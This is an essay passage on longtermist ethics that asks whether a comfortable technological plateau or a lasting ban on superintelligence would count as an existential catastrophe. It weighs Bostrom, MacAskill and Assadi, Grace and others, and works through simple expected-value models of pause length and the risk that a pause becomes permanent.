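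Cremer and Kemp's evidence about public opinion is indirect. They cite a survey in which 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism, and a 2007 survey of the World Transhumanist Association, in which 90% of the 760 respondents were men. Neither figure shows what people think of a plateau. They also accept that a moral view's popularity is not evidence of whether it is correct, but they worry that relying on one unusual view is risky when nobody knows which view is right.

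Bostrom asks for only a reasonably large part of humanity's potential, so it overstates his demand to count anything short of the full exploitation of available matter as failure. A billion-year society that could easily develop mature technology but preferred to live modestly would not be stagnant, though it might be what Bostrom calls a flawed realization.

Cremer and Kemp would separate the study of extinction and global catastrophe from the question of which forms of society are good. This would work well for extinction and collapse, since researchers can investigate the causes of both without agreeing on an ideal future. But it would probably remove comfortable plateaus from the field, because the main reason to call such a plateau a risk is the belief that something much better is possible.

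### A good life without mature technology

A stable, happy, low-technology society might not be a catastrophe in the ordinary sense, and Bostrom's definitions do not rule this out. Bostrom adds that an existential catastrophe could be beneficial if it prevented a worse one that was otherwise certain. A plateau that saved humanity from certain extinction would be an example.

He also argues that people who are not utilitarians have reason to avoid existential catastrophe, and quotes the philosopher Robert Adams, who sees the future of humanity as a vast project shared across generations. This project includes the search for a more just and peaceful society, science, philosophy, the arts, particular cultural traditions, and the lives of our children and grandchildren. Extinction would end all of this. A plateau would cut short some of the science, but people could go on making their society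 more just, writing music and raising children. Adams also values continuity with the past, which a plateau might preserve better than a rapid transformation into something posthuman. Adams's view therefore supports avoiding extinction much more strongly than avoiding a plateau.

Bostrom's argument from option value applies better to plateaus. We may be badly wrong about what is valuable, and we may not yet be able to imagine the best futures. He therefore wants humanity to gain knowledge, judgment, coordination and technology without corrupting its values, so that later generations can recognize good outcomes and bring them about. He imagines a reliable genie who will grant humanity any wish for its future. Even if everyone agreed on the wish, they might choose a future that looked ideal at the time but was dismally flawed. A society that made a pleasant plateau permanent would run the same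 risk.

This is a good reason not to choose a plateau irrevocably, but it does not make a plateau comparable to extinction. People on a plateau can still think about ethics and improve their institutions, while extinction leaves nobody to do either.

Another way to defend the plateau is to deny that value keeps growing in proportion to the number of lives. MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond Existential Risk*, describe a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion people who are free, peaceful and wonderfully happy. They would not trade a guarantee of it for a gamble with a 0.1% chance of an even better future and a 99.9% chance of painless extinction. If that intuition is right, the best possible future is less than a thousand times as good as this utopia. The utopia still makes technological progress, so it is not a plateau, but it would be odd if stopping that progress removed nearly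 all of its value.

One can express this idea by putting an upper limit on value. For example, let the value of *n* good lives be

V = tanh(*n* / 10¹⁶)

The function tanh rises almost linearly at first and then levels off at 1. A billion-year plateau with 10¹⁶ lives would have a value of 0.76, so stagnation would lose about a quarter of the maximum value, while extinction now would lose almost all of it.

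MacAskill and Assadi reject an upper limit on total value as a solution. Such a limit makes the value of our actions depend on how many good lives there have been in ancient societies or on distant planets, which seems irrelevant. Also, if the universe already contains so much life that humanity can change the total only slightly, the value we add is still almost proportional to the number of good lives we add, so a plateau again seems to have very little value compared with a mature civilization.

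Greaves suggests another way to classify a future in which humanity never settles space, as a missed gain. Suppose such a future is worth 1, a future in space is worth 10, and the chance of reaching space is only 1%. Expected value is then 1.09, and learning that humanity will never leave Earth lowers it by about 8%. That is disappointing, but far less than the large fraction that her definition of existential catastrophe requires. This reply works only if the future in space is moderately more valuable. If it is 10³⁶ times as valuable, a 1% chance of it makes up almost all of the expected value, and losing that chance is an existential catastrophe by her definition.

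Greaves adds that a catastrophe is naturally understood as an event, and never settling space is not one. If a regime that bans new technology took power in a coup, that would be an event, but a slow decline in the number of researchers might not be.

### Futures between catastrophe and success

Maxipok works best if every outcome that avoids catastrophe is about equally good. MacAskill and Assadi argue that it depends on a two-way division of futures, in which most are either nearly worthless or nearly as good as possible. They call this assumption "Dichotomy". To show what it leaves out, they divide the effect of an action into two parts. Let P be the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe and K the expected value of the future if humanity does avoid it. Compared with a baseline *b*, an action *x* changes expected value by

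(Pₓ − P_b) K_b + Pₓ (Kₓ − K_b)

The part before the plus sign is the action's "existential impact", and the part after it is its "trajectory impact".

In MacAskill and Assadi's main example, a strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction by bioterrorism from 1% to 0%, but its permanent authoritarian controls would make the whole future 5% less valuable. If K_b is 1, the existential impact is +0.01 and the trajectory impact is −0.05. Following Maxipok would mean choosing the government, even though its net impact is −0.04.

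MacAskill and Assadi quote a reply in which Bostrom suggests that many sufficiently good civilizations would "asymptote to the optimal track". They answer that an immortal dictator might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid hearing the arguments.

A very long but temporary stagnation tests Dichotomy. Torres complains that the word "permanent" excludes a civilization that is crippled for millions or even billions of years and then recovers. Bostrom, though, calls a delay of several million years "brief". An Effective Altruism Forum entry edited by Pablo (2023) estimates that each decade of delay may reduce all attainable value by a billionth. At that rate, the loss would be 0.1% after ten million years of stagnation and 10% after a billion. So if we add up all possible lives, there is a sharp division between temporary and permanent stagnation. If only lives on Earth count, the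 division disappears, because half a billion years of misery ruins half of the available time whether or not a recovery follows.

A temporary stagnation can also do permanent damage. MacAskill and Assadi describe a dictator who holds power for ten years, uses that time to secure another twenty, and then uses advanced AI to make the regime permanent. A different regime might block new technology for a thousand years and then fall, leaving institutions that make the rest of the future 5% less valuable. At Pablo's rate, the delay reduces attainable value by one ten-millionth, so the institutions do 500,000 times as much harm. But humanity still reaches maturity and keeps 95% of the value, so under maxipok this is an OK outcome.

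Partial stagnation creates a bigger problem. MacAskill and Assadi think that different groups might divide up space and that each could defend its territory indefinitely. Suppose that half of the star systems belong to groups that permanently reject advanced technology and use the systems for almost nothing. This is not permanent stagnation, because humanity as a whole has reached maturity. It is not flawed realization either, because humanity still achieves half of the possible value. If extinction would cost 10⁵² lives, as Bostrom estimates, this outcome loses about half that number and is half as bad, but maxipok gives the loss no weight.

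One commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a forum summary of the paper, replies that maxipok is a heuristic and should be judged by whether it gives good answers more often than other rules. The commenter thinks maxipok might need only a weaker assumption, that most of the lasting changes that take us away from the best futures would leave us with less than 10% of those futures' value. That assumption would justify maxipok in many cases, but not in the case of the divided universe, which the commenter accepts as an exception.

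Another commenter defends maxipok as easier to coordinate around, since the United States, China and Russia might agree not to end the world but would find it much harder to agree on which values to make permanent. This is a good argument for cooperation against extinction but a much weaker one for stagnation, because a government can be fully committed to human survival and still aim for a peaceful, sustainable plateau.

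## Whether a lasting halt to AI would be permanent stagnation

Governments could cause permanent stagnation by halting the development of advanced AI to prevent extinction. Whether they did would depend on how long the halt lasted and how much humanity could progress without advanced AI.

A pause stops AI development for a limited time. Even a thousand-year pause is not permanent stagnation if people then resume development and reach technological maturity. A conditional ban has no end date, but it lapses when researchers meet a stated condition, such as showing that a superintelligence would be safe. Only an endless ban, which has no end date or condition for lifting it, can be permanent stagnation.

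The wording of a law doesn't determine whether a halt is temporary or permanent. A treaty that forbids superintelligence "for ever" may collapse within ten years. A conditional ban can last forever if nobody can meet its condition. If a law requires a mathematical proof that a system will never harm anyone, and no such proof exists, superintelligence stays illegal for good unless somebody changes the law, even if the drafters hoped to build it one day.

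### Maturity without superintelligence

An endless ban causes permanent stagnation only if humanity cannot reach maturity without superintelligence. One argument that it cannot is that maturity requires productivity close to the feasible maximum. A superintelligence would do practically all intellectual work better than people, so an economy without one would fall far short of that maximum.

But superintelligence is by definition a kind of AI, and AI may not be the only way to far exceed present human abilities. Genetic engineering might produce people much cleverer than anyone alive today, and whole-brain emulation might run human minds on computers at many times their normal speed. These people or emulations might eventually invent nearly everything that a superintelligence could, even if it took them a million years.

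A broader ban would close more of these routes. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue in a 2025 book that superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, propose a very broad one. According to *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026), they want nations to ban advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it, and research into better AI algorithms. If permanent, this ban would probably also rule out brain emulation, which needs very powerful computers, and it would leave most research to humans. Progress might then be as slow as it is for the small, stable group of researchers in Jones's equation.

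A ban on superintelligence alone leaves more routes to maturity than a broader ban, but it is harder to keep up forever. Computers would keep improving, and Bostrom warns that a halt might hold only until people can run a superintelligence on consumer hardware, when nobody could enforce it. A permanent ban would probably have to freeze computing as well, or monitor everyone who owns a computer. The premise that maturity requires superintelligence is therefore doubtful under a narrow ban, but quite plausible under a ban that could last.

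It also matters when the ban begins. Suppose researchers learn how to build a safe superintelligence within five years, but voters never let them build it. That civilization could quickly develop the remaining technologies, so it is arguably mature already, and its refusal would count as a flawed realization. The loss is the same, but a ban causes stagnation in the strict sense only if it begins early enough to stop people from learning how to build one.

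### Bostrom's worry about a "permafrost"

Bostrom was already worried in 2013 that protection against dangerous technology could go too far, as his footnote on global surveillance shows.

Ten years later, in a 2023 interview with the British website UnHerd, he applied the same worry to AI. He said it would be tragic if humanity never developed advanced AI, because he thinks every path to a really great future leads through superintelligence. He had begun to fear a "permafrost", in which AI becomes so stigmatized that nobody can say anything good about it and a permanent ban follows. He considered this unlikely, but less unlikely than it had been a year earlier. He still wanted people to be slightly more concerned about AI than they were.

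He also told UnHerd that waiting a thousand years would be dangerous, since civilization was unlikely to stay on track for that long. Advanced synthetic biology and then molecular nanotechnology might arrive before AI, and humanity would have to survive each separately. If AI came first and went well, he expected it to handle the other two dangers.

Suppose each of the three technologies has a 10% chance of killing everyone when it arrives, and a successful superintelligence makes the other two safe. The total risk is then 10% if superintelligence comes first and about 27% if it comes last. Even if rushing raised the risk from superintelligence to 25%, developing it first would still be slightly safer than developing it carefully but last. This argument favours haste only if the other technologies would arrive during the wait, which is much more likely in a thousand-year ban than in a ten-year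 pause. Bostrom also conceded that people need some time to prepare for AI.

### Forty years or fourteen hundred

In the 2026 paper, Bostrom asks what would be best for people who are alive now. About 170,000 of them die every day, and he argues that superintelligence might prevent most of these deaths by curing disease and reversing ageing. Without it, he assumes that the average person has 40 years left. With it, everyone would have the yearly risk of death of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that launching a superintelligence immediately kills everyone, launching it now gives people more expected years than never launching it when

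(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds whenever *x* is below about 97%, but that threshold depends heavily on the assumed gain. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy from 40 years to only 60, the highest acceptable risk would be 33%, or 67% if life afterwards were also twice as good.

The 97% is calculated entirely from the lifespans of existing people, so it doesn't measure how bad permanent stagnation would be. Bostrom leaves the interests of future generations for later work. If we count future generations and treat stagnation as no better than extinction, launching is better than *never* launching at any risk below 100%. If stagnation keeps 76% of the value of a good future, as in the earlier example with an upper limit on value, launching is better only when the risk is below 24%.

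Most people who want a halt are not proposing to wait for ever, however, and the two perspectives differ much more over how long to wait. Let *p*₀ be the risk of catastrophe today, and suppose that safety research reduces it at a continuous rate *r*. In Bostrom's model, the launch date that gives existing people the most years of life is

*t* = (1/*r*) ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

where *m*₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40) and *m*₁ is the rate after a successful one (1/1,400). If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is about eight months. After that, the people who die while waiting outweigh the gain in safety.

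Someone who cares only about humanity's long-term survival would replace the death rate of individuals with the yearly risk of extinction from other causes. With the earlier figure of 0.1% and the same rate of safety progress, the best wait is about 29 years, assuming that a successful launch removes the other dangers. By then the risk from AI would be below 1%. Bostrom notes that his 2003 work showed that even very long delays could be best on an impersonal view, if they made existential catastrophe less likely.

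Bostrom's more detailed model favours a short pause late in development, an approach he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Researchers might learn a great deal about safety within weeks or months of having a system that is ready to become superintelligent, and progress might stay fast for another year or so before slowing. The best pause is often a few months or a few years.

Counting years of life leaves out much that living people want. Someone might accept a 90% risk of dying for a chance at another thousand years, but refuse if losing the gamble would also kill everyone else and prevent future generations. Bostrom suggests that concern for grandchildren, which favours waiting, might roughly cancel concern for ageing parents, which favours haste. But nothing similar offsets the wish for humanity to continue, which also favours waiting. The model also leaves out outcomes worse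 than death, such as permanent servitude under whoever controls the AI, and including them would lower the acceptable risk.

Better medicine might also extend lives without superintelligence. Bostrom says that if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years before launching it, because most of them would still be alive to benefit.

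### Would people ever restart?

Bostrom lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. Most would make AI more dangerous or discredit later warnings without stopping AI permanently. Research might move to less scrupulous countries or into secret military projects. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the halt, so that AI advances explosively when it ends. But two of the harms could lead towards stagnation. A state that builds a strong apparatus to enforce a pause might become more totalitarian, and a brief moratorium might become permanent, which he calls a "permaban".

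A permaban could happen without anyone intending it. In a footnote, Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who resolves to get into cold water but always balks at the edge. At each planned launch date, the danger is immediate and the benefits are still some way off, so people postpone the launch again. A permaban could also happen if the decision always belonged to people who were neither very old nor very sick, since each new group would have its own reasons to wait.

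Competition would probably prevent this, as he acknowledges, so the danger depends on who is in charge of the halt. If a leading company slows down on its own, the pause ends when a rival catches up. A national moratorium can last longer, especially if it results from a political movement that stigmatizes superintelligence. A tightly enforced international ban is the most likely to become permanent, because development could not continue elsewhere. But a loosely enforced ban would leave development to the countries that refused to join or were willing to cheat.

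In *Live disagreements with people around me*, the AI researcher Katja Grace (2026) says that a halt is unlikely to last an extremely long time. She reasons that people are unlikely to forget about AI if it is so valuable, and she sees no reason to assume that our descendants will be less able to decide than we are. She compares the worry about a permanent halt to that of a person on fire who refuses to let anyone put out the flames, in case they can never get warm again.

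Although Bostrom's swimmer hasn't forgotten about the water, Grace's argument against strict permanence is still strong. Every later generation would have to make the same choice to keep the halt in place, and even a small yearly chance of its ending adds up, as it does for a regime that blocks technology.

Humanity might not survive until the ban ends, though. If the ban has a 1% chance of ending each year, and the yearly risk of extinction from other causes is 0.1%, extinction has about a 9% chance of coming first. If the ban has only a 0.1% chance of ending each year, that chance rises to 50%. This would usually count as extinction rather than permanent stagnation, but humanity would still have lost its future because of the ban.

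In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*, wolajacy (2026), a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, argues on economic grounds that a pause would probably bring on an "AI winter" and that restarting would be difficult. On this account, AI progress depends on rising investment and Moore's law (the long-run improvement in computer chips). Investment in turn depends on momentum, and investors are easily frightened, as they were during the recent crisis around Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia.

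This could well make a short pause last much longer than planned, but it is a poor argument for permanence. wolajacy accepts that Moore's law works in the long run, and if computing keeps getting cheaper, a restart needs less and less investment. After the price of computing halves ten times, a billion-dollar training run would cost about a million dollars. The winter could last forever only if chips also stopped improving. The argument also conflicts with the fear of an explosive restart, which depends on hardware and algorithms advancing during the halt.

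### How the ban would end

The treaty Yudkowsky and Soares want would have unlimited duration, but Bostrom reads them as wanting humanity to build superintelligence eventually, presumably after a very long delay. They suggest a team of genetically engineered geniuses could help the world through the transition. The geniuses would first have to be born and grow up, so the halt would last decades even if everything went to plan. If genetic engineering never produced people who could solve the problem, the halt might never end.

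Both men also contributed to *The Problem*, in which Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) make the case for a halt. They expect human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like the field's current understanding or methods. That leaves open whether building it would be acceptable with a much better understanding, so their view fits a conditional ban better than an endless one.

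For a conditional ban to end well, people must be able to make AI development safer and judge its risks, as well as stop it. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2026) names three things that help people develop AI safely: "capability restraint", the ability to steer and hold back AI development when safety requires it; "safety progress", the ability to develop new capabilities safely; and "risk evaluation", the ability to track and forecast how dangerous a step would be. With restraint alone, a society could impose a ban but would never have good grounds to lift it. If a ban also stopped most safety research, the conditions for lifting it might never be met.

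A conditional ban could also limit how far AI may exceed human ability and let laboratories pass that limit only after showing adequate safeguards. Someone might support such a limit in the hope of passing it one day, yet prefer never building superintelligence to surrendering human control. If both outcomes would be existential catastrophes, maxipok gives no reason to prefer either. Anyone who prefers never building superintelligence must therefore think that a world without it keeps some value that a loss of control would destroy.

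### How much risk of permanence is acceptable

Suppose that launching superintelligence now has a 20% chance of ending in existential catastrophe, and that a pause would reduce this to 10%. Let *q* be the chance that the pause becomes permanent. If permanent stagnation is as great a loss as extinction, the pause is worthwhile when

(1 − *q*) × 0.9 > 0.8

so *q* must be below about 11%. The figures are only illustrative, but the calculation is easy to extend. Let *b* be the chance that something else destroys humanity during the pause, and *s* the value of permanent stagnation, where a good future is worth 1. The highest acceptable chance of permanence is then

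*q* = [0.9 − 0.8/(1 − *b*)] / (0.9 − *s*)

| Assumptions | Highest acceptable chance of permanence |
|---|---|
| No other risk, stagnation worth nothing | 11% |
| 50-year pause, 0.1% yearly risk from other causes | 6.6% |
| 100-year pause, 0.1% yearly risk from other causes | 1.8% |
| No other risk, stagnation worth half of a good future | 25% |
| No other risk, stagnation worth 76% of a good future | 71% |
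| 50-year pause, 0.1% yearly risk, stagnation worth half | 15% |

With a 0.1% yearly risk from other causes, a pause longer than about 118 years isn't worthwhile even if it is certain to end, because the other dangers cancel the whole gain in safety. If there is no other risk and stagnation is worth more than 80% of a good future, a pause is worthwhile even if it is certain to become permanent. Someone who thinks comfortable stagnation would be nearly as good as a future in space therefore has little reason to fear a permanent pause, unless stagnation itself is likely to end in extinction.

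The estimate of AI risk matters just as much. Bensinger and colleagues quote the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who said he would tell governments that AI has a 10% chance of wiping out humanity within 20 years, but also that he puts the existential threat above 50%. If a pause would halve the risk and permanent stagnation is worth nothing, a pause is worthwhile only if its chance of becoming permanent is below about 5% when the risk starts at 10%, or 33% when it starts at 50%. For someone who thinks a pause would cut the risk from 95% to 50%, the threshold is 90%. Grace and Bostrom could therefore agree about how likely a halt is to become permanent and still disagree about whether to halt AI.

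Stricter enforcement probably increases both the reduction in risk and the chance that a halt becomes permanent. For example, a voluntary slowdown might lower the risk from 20% to 18% and have a 0.1% chance of becoming permanent, while a global ban might lower the risk to 5%. If permanent stagnation is worth nothing, the ban is better as long as its chance of becoming permanent is below about 14%.
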